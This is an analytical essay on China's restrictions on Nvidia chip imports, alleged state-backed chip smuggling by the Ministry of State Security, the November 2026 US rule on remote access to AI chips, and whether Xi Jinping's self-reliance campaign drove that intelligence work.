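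Wounded pride may also have contributed to China's move against Nvidia purchases. On 15 July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting. The internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry responded by moving against the purchases, according to TweakTown's *China pushing to ban foreign chips from being used for AI inference*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The agencies also had a policy reason to act, because Lutnick had described the kind of dependence Xi had been warning about since 2016.

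In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major Chinese ports had begun strict checks on chip shipments. They first looked for Nvidia models that regulators had told companies not to buy, and later also for smuggled chips whose sale to China breaks US export controls. If the report is right, customs officers were looking for the same goods that another part of the Chinese state was allegedly helping to smuggle.

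Around that time, officials also restricted foreign chips in data centres built with state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would review projects further along one by one, according to investingLive (2025). Business Standard, citing Reuters, reports that the restrictions stopped some projects before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

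The H200 was a harder test because it is much more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 Washington began to consider H200 licences case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) reports that in late April Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. The state newspaper Global Times blamed Nvidia's demand for full, non-refundable payment in advance. Trivium points instead to a speech on 29 April in which Ding Xuexiang said China's AI had to follow "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment. Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) cites market sources who said that by July Beijing was directly pressing the large AI companies to use more Chinese chips.

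Some H200s did reach China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's forecast included no more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports that Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, confirms the halt.

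Beijing had probably done more than Washington to limit sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

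The 600,000 figure is uncertain. Even at $20,000 a chip, the stock would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia sold to China that quarter. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters or to other buyers, or the estimate may be too high. But even a fifth of that stock would exceed the known deliveries to any of these companies.

Beijing does not reject every foreign chip. In September it reportedly told some companies it planned to let them buy a newer Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026) credits this to the news site The Information and notes that The Next Web had not verified it.

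Chinese companies have continued to want Nvidia's products. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on them in 2027, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers.

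### How many Chinese chips replace an Nvidia chip

Huawei's 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, can perform about 0.8 quadrillion calculations a second, compared with about one quadrillion for Nvidia's H200 at the same precision. On paper, a company would need about 12,500 910Cs to match 10,000 H200s.

In practice, a buyer would probably need more Huawei 910Cs to match Nvidia's H200s than the chips' specifications suggest. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C did about 60% of the work of an H100, the H200's predecessor, when answering users' requests. At that rate, 10,000 H200s would do the work of at least 17,000 910Cs. The buyer would also have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's B200, which Washington has not cleared for China, performs about 2.25 quadrillion calculations a second, so even on paper 10,000 of them would equal about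 28,000 910Cs.

Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system uses 384 of them and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it needs almost four times as much electricity. To reduce the cost of that electricity, Chinese authorities have offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that buy domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

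Supply is a bigger problem than performance. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. If the Hong Kong estimate is right, the H200s stored there have more computing power than all of those 910Cs combined. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions.

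The gap may also be growing. Huawei has published plans for its AI chips up to 2028. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the company "stalled" because Nvidia plans much faster improvement. McGuire supports keeping the export controls, and a wide gap helps his case, but readers can check his claim against the two companies' published plans. Huawei is more hopeful, and in 2025 it told Ding that China could become self-sufficient in some critical areas of AI within three years, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency. Even on Huawei's timetable, self-sufficiency in those areas would take several years.

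### Four explanations and what they predict

A government could promote Chinese chips and still want foreign ones for several reasons. The reason would affect which chips a covert effort looked for and where they went.

| Explanation | Chips sought | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap until Chinese chips improve | Powerful chips in bulk | AI and cloud companies |
| Study by Chinese designers | A few of the newest chips, plus technical documents | Huawei, other designers and state laboratories |
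| Supply for favoured users | The best chips, in modest numbers | Military, security and selected research bodies |
| Agencies with different aims | Whatever an agency's clients need, including chips that other agencies block | Companies and institutes close to that agency |

The large smuggling cases look most like a stopgap, since the New York prosecutors allege bulk shipments of powerful chips. Chinese AI companies need such chips. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed their lack of computing power to the export controls, weaker and scarcer Chinese chips, and far less access to capital. Trivium estimates that Chinese AI labs earn about a hundredth of their American rivals' revenue, and says the industry has warned for months that it cannot serve all its customers.

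Prices also suggest strong Chinese demand for foreign chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university agreed in October 2026 to pay 437,350 yuan, about $61,000, for each of two H200s, and that a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times its level a year earlier. Buyers may not have paid the quoted price, and some of the increase may come from Beijing's own refusal to let more chips in.

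That refusal seriously weakens the stopgap explanation as an account of state policy. If China's leaders wanted H200s for the whole industry, they could approve the imports instead of having intelligence officers smuggle in the same chip at a higher price and at the risk of scandal. A covert stopgap makes more sense for the B200 and newer chips, which Chinese companies cannot buy legally and Chinese factories cannot yet match.

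A desire to study foreign chips would explain why the MSS wants information about the chip industry, but it does not explain shipments of thousands of chips, because engineers need only a handful of samples. They can open a processor, photograph its layers and work out much of the design, as commercial laboratories routinely do. The samples reveal much less about how a factory makes the chip with few defects. China is weakest in this area, and technical documents would help it more there.

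Supplying favoured users is a better reason for the ministry to be involved in procurement. A military institute or a security agency has little hope of getting a US licence and might not want a supplier to know what it is working on. A covert channel remains useful to such a buyer even when Alibaba can buy H200s openly. The military tender documents that Reuters found and the links between defence groups and the companies around Alice Huang both fit this pattern, but neither shows the ministry supplying anyone. State-funded data centres are officially supposed to avoid foreign processors, so a favoured user in one of them would also need an exemption or some discretion.

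Different agencies may also want different things. The industry ministry wants Chinese chipmakers to grow, while a security agency worried about American AI may want the best Chinese models as soon as possible. Trivium calls the refusal to admit H200s a "huge mistake" that protects chipmakers at the direct expense of AI companies, which gives agencies a reason to fight over chip imports. The customs checks on smuggled chips are the best evidence that they have fought over it. The MSS has clashed with economic officials before, over foreign investment in March 2024.

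But a single policy could lead to much the same behavior. Leaders could reserve most of the commercial market for Huawei, admit a few foreign chips where Chinese ones fall short, and supply some sensitive users in secret. Customs officers would not need to know about the secret supply. The reported approval of the RTX Pro 5500 is as consistent with this policy as with a quarrel between agencies, because officials may have judged that the chip would take fewer sales from Chinese chipmakers.

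The timing partly explains the apparent contradiction. The MSS campaign was reportedly under way by late 2024, before the H20 warning, the customs checks and the order on data centres. Chinese companies were then still buying H20s in large numbers, and the shortage of better chips came mainly from US controls. The ministry could have sought chips as a stopgap in 2024 and later sought them for favoured users or research, or the bureaucracy could have continued the campaign after policy changed. The officials' account doesn't include which chips the working group sought in 2026, so either explanation is possible.

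The most plausible reason for the ministry to keep smuggling chips in late 2026 is to supply favoured users, because this explains why the state would run a covert channel while turning away legal supplies. Ordinary commercial demand is enough to explain most of the known trade.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies have also worked around the shortage by renting chips abroad, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to limit this, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing controls.

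The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

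"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

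That is enough for much research and for running smaller services, but companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres linked to work as one. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

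The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless they are for qualifying American-owned users. BIS gives the risk of diversion as the reason. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

With less computing power to rent, Chinese companies have more reason to buy Chinese chips. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, a Global Times article, mentions the new restrictions and praises more than ten Chinese chipmakers for getting SenseTime's new model, SenseNova Loop-9B, to run on their hardware the day it was released. That is useful progress, but the model appears from its name to be small, and running a model is much easier than training it. The reported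 change in the three companies' 2027 budgets covers computing services as well as chips, which is consistent with a response to the rule. The change came about two weeks after the rule took effect, but also after a year and a half of pressure from Beijing, so it is hard to estimate how much the rule influenced the decision.

The same shortage makes covert supply more valuable. A company that used to rent 5,000 B200s legally in Malaysia may now pay more for smuggled ones at home, or pay someone to hide its Chinese parent from a data-centre operator, since the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. Business fronts of the kind Joske describes are well suited to this, but no public evidence so far shows the ministry doing it for computing customers.

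Higher prices may not lead to more smuggling, because the new licences should make it harder to buy servers for an undisclosed customer in Malaysia and Singapore, which have been important stops on the known routes. If the licences work, fewer chips will reach China illegally, each of them will be worth more, and smugglers with a state's help will have a larger advantage over others.

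## Does Xi's campaign explain the intelligence work? The argument step by step

If the ministry's chip work is "part of" Xi's drive for self-reliance, as Nagaland Post put it, the campaign could have driven the work in a strong or a weak sense:

- The campaign ordered the work. Someone carrying out Xi's policy told the ministry to get chips or chip secrets, and without that instruction the working group would not exist.
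- The campaign made the work a higher priority. The ministry would have done some of it anyway, but later, on a smaller scale, or without a team that reports to the minister.
- The campaign supplied the language. The ministry would have done exactly the same work, and officials describe it in Xi's terms because that helps them get approval and money.

The best evidence of an order would be the instruction itself. Showing a higher priority requires a change in the ministry's effort that follows the campaign and that other causes do not fully explain. Chen's articles repeat Xi's phrases, which is enough to establish the claim about language for his public writing.

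### Four premises

Both of the stronger claims depend on the same argument:

1. Xi made chokeholds a national priority.
2. The Party turned that priority into an organised effort.
3. The MSS received a part in the effort.
4. The MSS did its chip work because it had received that part.

Xi's speeches support premise 1 about as well as public documents can. As early as 2014, he told officials to build a national security system that covered science and technology as well as military and nuclear matters, according to the Center for Strategic Translation. The National Security Law of July 2015 then made technology one of eleven areas in which the state has security tasks, according to a summary by the Institute of Metal Research, a state laboratory. A 1993 law of the same name had dealt mainly with the duties of state security agencies, especially counter-espionage.

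Xi inherited the goal of self-sufficiency. The 2006 science plan already aimed for it in eleven priority fields, so a sceptic could say that any Chinese leader with the same dependence on foreign suppliers would have pursued it. But the Center describes technology policy becoming more concerned with security and more state-directed in the 2010s. The argument also requires only that the goal ranked high by the time the ministry began its chip work, and by 2022 it clearly did.

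The best evidence for premise 2 is the technology commission of 2023. The government had already been organising chip work for years. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion at the time) in its first round. The results were mixed. In the summer of 2022 Party investigators announced inquiries into several people who ran the fund or managed its money. HSMC, a Wuhan company backed by a district government, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced chips but collapsed without selling any.

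Such a badly run effort may not have been organised enough to give an intelligence agency clear instructions. Premise 2 still holds, because leaders had set goals and assigned roles, even if some people filled them poorly. The disorder weakens the claim that the campaign ordered the spying more, because officials who could not keep track of a chip fund's money may also have struggled to send the MSS a useful list of what to get. But these failures also gave China's leaders another reason to want foreign chips.

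Premise 3 has some support in security documents. On 14 April 2022, the office of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body above the MSS, published a study handbook on Xi's security thinking. One part, which the Center translated, is about safeguarding technological security. The handbook came out almost six months before the US controls on AI chips, so security officials already had technology on their agenda.

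In an April 2024 article, Chen tied the subject to his own agency by listing core technologies among its struggles. He also mentioned coordination mechanisms for key areas and important projects, and a National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025 that covers planning for security together with economic development. Any of these could include an assignment on chips. The Party has not published the strategy, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains one.

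Other accounts of Chen's ministry contain little or nothing about chips. In February 2025, when the alleged campaign was already under way, Greitens described Chen's priorities as security laws, political discipline, scrutiny of foreign businesses, public education and contacts with foreign counterparts. She stressed that the ministry has had a domestic focus from the start. Chinascope's *China’s Security Chief* summarises another article Chen published in April 2024, and the summary covers the same five struggles but does not mention technology. Cowhig presents the ministry's September 2026 writing on AI mostly as a warning about foreign espionage and threats to Party rule.

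All three worked from public material, so their silence about chips is not very surprising. Greitens left out most of the ministry's hacking because it is so hard to verify, and a secret procurement team would be at least as hard to see.

A more serious problem with premise 3 is that "a part" is ambiguous. Public documents assign the ministry a part in protecting Chinese technology, while the officials who spoke to the Times described a part in acquiring foreign technology. The documents prove the premise if it is about protection, but protection would not explain the smuggling. A part in acquisition could explain it, but the only evidence for that is what unnamed officials said. Anyone who quotes Chen's articles as confirmation of the alleged smuggling is treating evidence of protection as evidence of acquisition.

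Premise 4 makes the causal claim. The main evidence is the name of the group's assignment, "counter-blockade" work. Anadolu Ajansı adds that the group aims to overcome Western barriers to technologies it considers critical to China's rise. If ministry staff describe the job this way among themselves, they see it as part of Xi's campaign. Chen's personal supervision of the group also seems significant, because he is a former aide to Xi. The court record does not support the claim, since published US charges do not name the ministry, as 范 pointed out.

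But a ministry that began the work for another reason would probably give it the same name, and Chen might supervise it only because a smuggling scandal would be embarrassing. The best reply is that Chinese espionage has changed before when Xi changed his policy. In September 2015 he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited military reforms and American pressure. Greitens cites analysts who think that hackers linked to the MSS have since overtaken the military's in skill and reach.

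So top leaders' decisions seem to affect how much of this work Chinese agencies do and which agency does it. That makes it more plausible that the campaign raised the priority of chip work, but it is only weak evidence that anyone ordered it.

The argument is weakest where it links the ministry's work to an instruction from Xi's campaign. Suppose a reader treats premises 1 and 2 as certain and gives the officials a 75 per cent chance of being right about the ministry's role in acquiring chips. If the reader then gives a 50 per cent chance that this work goes back to an instruction from the campaign, the probability that the campaign ordered it is a little under 40 per cent (0.75 × 0.5). More speeches by Xi or more details about the commission's meetings would hardly change that figure.

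### What the dates allow

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some candidates. The operation was running by late 2024 at the latest.

| Date | Event | Could it have started the work? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Xi defines core technologies | Yes, after a long delay |
| April and May 2018 | The US ban on ZTE and Xi's "chokehold" speech | Yes, after a long delay |
| 7 October 2022 | US controls on AI chips | Yes |
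| Late October 2022 | Chen becomes minister | Yes |
| March 2023 | The Party creates the technology commission | Only if the work began later |
| April 2024 | Chen ties core technologies to his agency's duties | Only if the work began in the following months |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | No |
| April 2026 | Chen adds blockades to his list | No |

Xi gave his speech in 2016, six and a half years before the earliest date on which Chen could have created the working group as minister. The speech may have set the goal, but something more recent must explain why the group appeared when it did.

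Within eight weeks in the autumn of 2022, Washington announced its chip controls, Xi addressed the Party Congress, Chen took over the ministry and OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Chen created the group in 2023, the date alone does not show whether he was reacting to the controls, settling into a new job or responding to the excitement about AI.

The order is a little clearer for the technology commission. Chen could have created the group at any time in the roughly 25 months from late October 2022 to late November 2024, and the Party created the commission between four and five months into that period. If every month was equally likely, the chance that the group came after the commission is about 80 per cent. Even if it did, the commission may have had nothing to do with the group's creation. The campaign could also be older than the group, because "at least two years" sets no earliest date,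 and some officers may have been looking for AI chips under Chen's predecessor.

The intelligence work was under way at least 17 months before Chen's April 2026 article, so the article cannot have started it. Faisal makes this less clear by writing that Chen "unveiled the expanded mission" in the article. That could still be accurate if Chen was making an existing task public, or if he wanted the whole ministry to take up work that a small team had been doing. The start of a new five-year plan may explain the article's timing better than any secret reason.

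Chen may have spoken publicly about this before April 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he complained in a Party publication in 2025 that some countries were trying everything to strangle China in critical technologies, and said competition had entered a phase of close combat. The April 2026 article, as reprinted by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, includes the close combat remark but not the complaint about strangling. Either Anadolu Ajansı mixed up two articles or Chen also used this kind of language in 2025, which would fit Jiang's report from that September. Even a statement in 2025 would have come too late to start the intelligence work.

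### US controls as the cause

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips openly before the autumn of 2022, and without export controls nobody would need to smuggle them. The controls are therefore a necessary cause of the smuggling, one of the working group's two reported jobs. China would have reason to pursue the other, obtaining secrets about chip design and manufacturing, even if it could buy the finished chips.

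A government that loses access to chips may well turn to its intelligence services even without a campaign like Xi's, as Russia's case suggests. Western governments cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned a network around a Moscow company, Serniya Engineering, which it accused of buying foreign technology at the direction of Russian intelligence services. In December 2022, American prosecutors charged several people in connection with the network, including a suspected officer of the FSB, Russia's main security service. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had been running its own campaign to replace imports since 2014.

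The controls explain the demand for smuggled chips better than they explain the ministry's involvement, because private traders were already willing to meet that demand for a profit. For the minister of state security to set up a team, someone in the government had to see the shortage as a danger to the state, not just a problem for Alibaba. Xi had been teaching officials to think this way since 2016, and in the Center's view the controls confirmed fears Beijing already had. The speeches and the controls probably reinforced each other.

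### Chinese technology espionage before 2022

The MSS was getting around American export controls long before AI chips existed. In 1993 a federal court in Virginia convicted Bin Wu, a Chinese national, and two associates of illegally exporting night-vision equipment to China. In *Chinese Intelligence Operations* (1994), Nicholas Eftimiades, a US intelligence analyst, described how the ministry had recruited Wu and sent him to the United States, where he set up companies to buy restricted technology. The case is quite similar to what the ministry allegedly does with AI chips, because it involved a trader with a business cover, goods that needed a licence, and intelligence officers in the background.

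Chips were also a target before Xi took power. In 2011 two Chinese nationals pleaded guilty in Virginia to conspiring to export radiation-hardened memory chips, which are used in satellites. According to prosecutors, their company supplied a state-owned space group. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world on behalf of a technology firm that worked with the MSS bureau in Tianjin. Neither man has stood trial. The alleged hacking began in about 2006, and its targets included companies that worked on computer processors.

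Some of the methods are familiar too. In 2019, a California jury convicted the engineer Yi-Chi Shih over a scheme to send high-speed chips with military uses to a company in Chengdu. An associate had posed as an American customer to get an American manufacturer to make the chips. Prosecutors in the recent server cases also allege that buyers lied about who would use the goods.

Most of the chip cases from before 2022 do not involve the ministry, and claims about the Chinese state's role have not always been proved. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, and UMC of Taiwan with stealing memory-chip designs from the American manufacturer Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

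The best-known scholarly account is *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi. The book describes a national system for finding foreign technology, acquiring it legally or illegally, and turning it into products and weapons. It came out in the year Xi became president, so nearly all of its evidence comes from his predecessors' time. A reader who accepted its account in 2013 could have predicted that Chinese agencies would go after AI chips without knowing Xi's views on chokeholds.

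Long practice explains why the ministry would know how to do this work, but not why chips would need a special team under the minister. If Xi's campaign made the difference, Chinese spies should have become more interested in chips after 2016 but before the broad controls of October 2022, and there are some signs that they did. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks of NXP, a Dutch chip designer, from late 2017 to early 2020. The break-in began before the ZTE ban. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that the same group had attacked at least seven chip companies in Taiwan and targeted source code and chip designs.

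This is weak evidence. A few cases cannot establish a trend, and the processor companies on the Tianjin hackers' list show that Chinese interest in chips was not new. American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei make the evidence from after early 2018 harder to interpret. It is also unclear whether the hackers at NXP worked for the MSS.

The ministry also has its own uses for chips. In April 2024 Chen wanted state security agencies to gather enormous amounts of data, make good use of powerful computing and develop advanced algorithms. Two years later he called for equipping them with AI. These plans give the ministry a reason to look for good processors even if its minister has no interest in making Chinese industry self-reliant.

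### Slogans as labels

Chinese officials and companies often present what they are doing, or would like to do, as a contribution to the leader's latest priority. In 2020 the Financial Times reported that thousands of Chinese companies had registered as chip businesses, and that one firm moving into the industry came from the seafood trade. Intelligence officers also need budgets and promotions, and calling a project "counter-blockade" work could help them get it funded.

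Chen did change his labels, for instance by moving core technologies under the heading of the struggle against blockades, but nothing in the two articles suggests that field officers changed what they did. If Xi had never spoken of chokeholds, Chen could have kept core technologies under their earlier heading.

But a slogan can also change intelligence work. The Center for Strategic Translation argues that in a Leninist system a theoretical framework has to come before a major reorganisation of the bureaucracy. Its example is Xi's security concept, which preceded higher spending on internal security and an expansion of the state security apparatus at lower levels. An official who adopts the leader's phrase only to please him may still receive staff and money that he then has to use. In that case the campaign has raised the priority of the work.

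Joske's reading of Chen's articles is consistent both with Chen wanting credit from the Party leadership and with the articles influencing what his officers do. Ambitious officers will usually do more of what their minister keeps telling them is important.

### With no chokehold speeches, or no controls

The explanations make different predictions about what the ministry would have done if history had gone differently.

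| Explanation | If Xi had never spoken of chokeholds | If Washington had imposed no controls |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's campaign ordered the work | No working group on chips | A group that collects chip secrets and has nothing to smuggle |
| Xi's campaign raised its priority | Some chip work, with less attention from the minister | More spying on the chip industry, and no smuggling |
| US controls created the need | Much the same group | Routine spying on the chip industry, and no group |
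| Agencies continued an old practice | Routine spying and some smuggling | Routine spying |
| Officials borrowed a slogan | The same group under another name | The same spying, without the word "blockade" |

Neither alternative history is easy to imagine. The United States has restricted some technology sales to China since the early Cold War, and almost any Chinese leader would have spoken about dependence on foreign chips after the ZTE ban. A more realistic comparison is with a leader who treated the shortage as a commercial problem and left companies to deal with it.

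Most of these explanations can be true at once. The controls made smuggling necessary, and the ministry had decades of practice at it. Xi's campaign gave Chen a political reason to supervise the work himself and a name for it. Only the two most extreme explanations conflict, namely that the group exists solely because someone ordered it as part of the campaign, and that officials just attached a slogan to work they would have done anyway.

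Xi's campaign may have ordered the work, but no instruction has been found, and the rival explanations account for most of the same facts. If the officials are right that the working group exists, the campaign most likely raised the priority of chip work. Old practice alone would probably have led to scattered efforts by provincial bureaus, and export controls alone could have left the smuggling to private traders. A team that reports to a minister who owes his career to Xi, and who had tied core technologies to his agency's duties by April 2024, looks more like a response to what Xi wanted. The main reason for doubt is the Russian case, which suggests that controls can be enough to bring a state's spies into the chip trade. It is uncertain how much of the extra effort came from Xi and how much from Washington, but the smuggling would not have happened without the controls.
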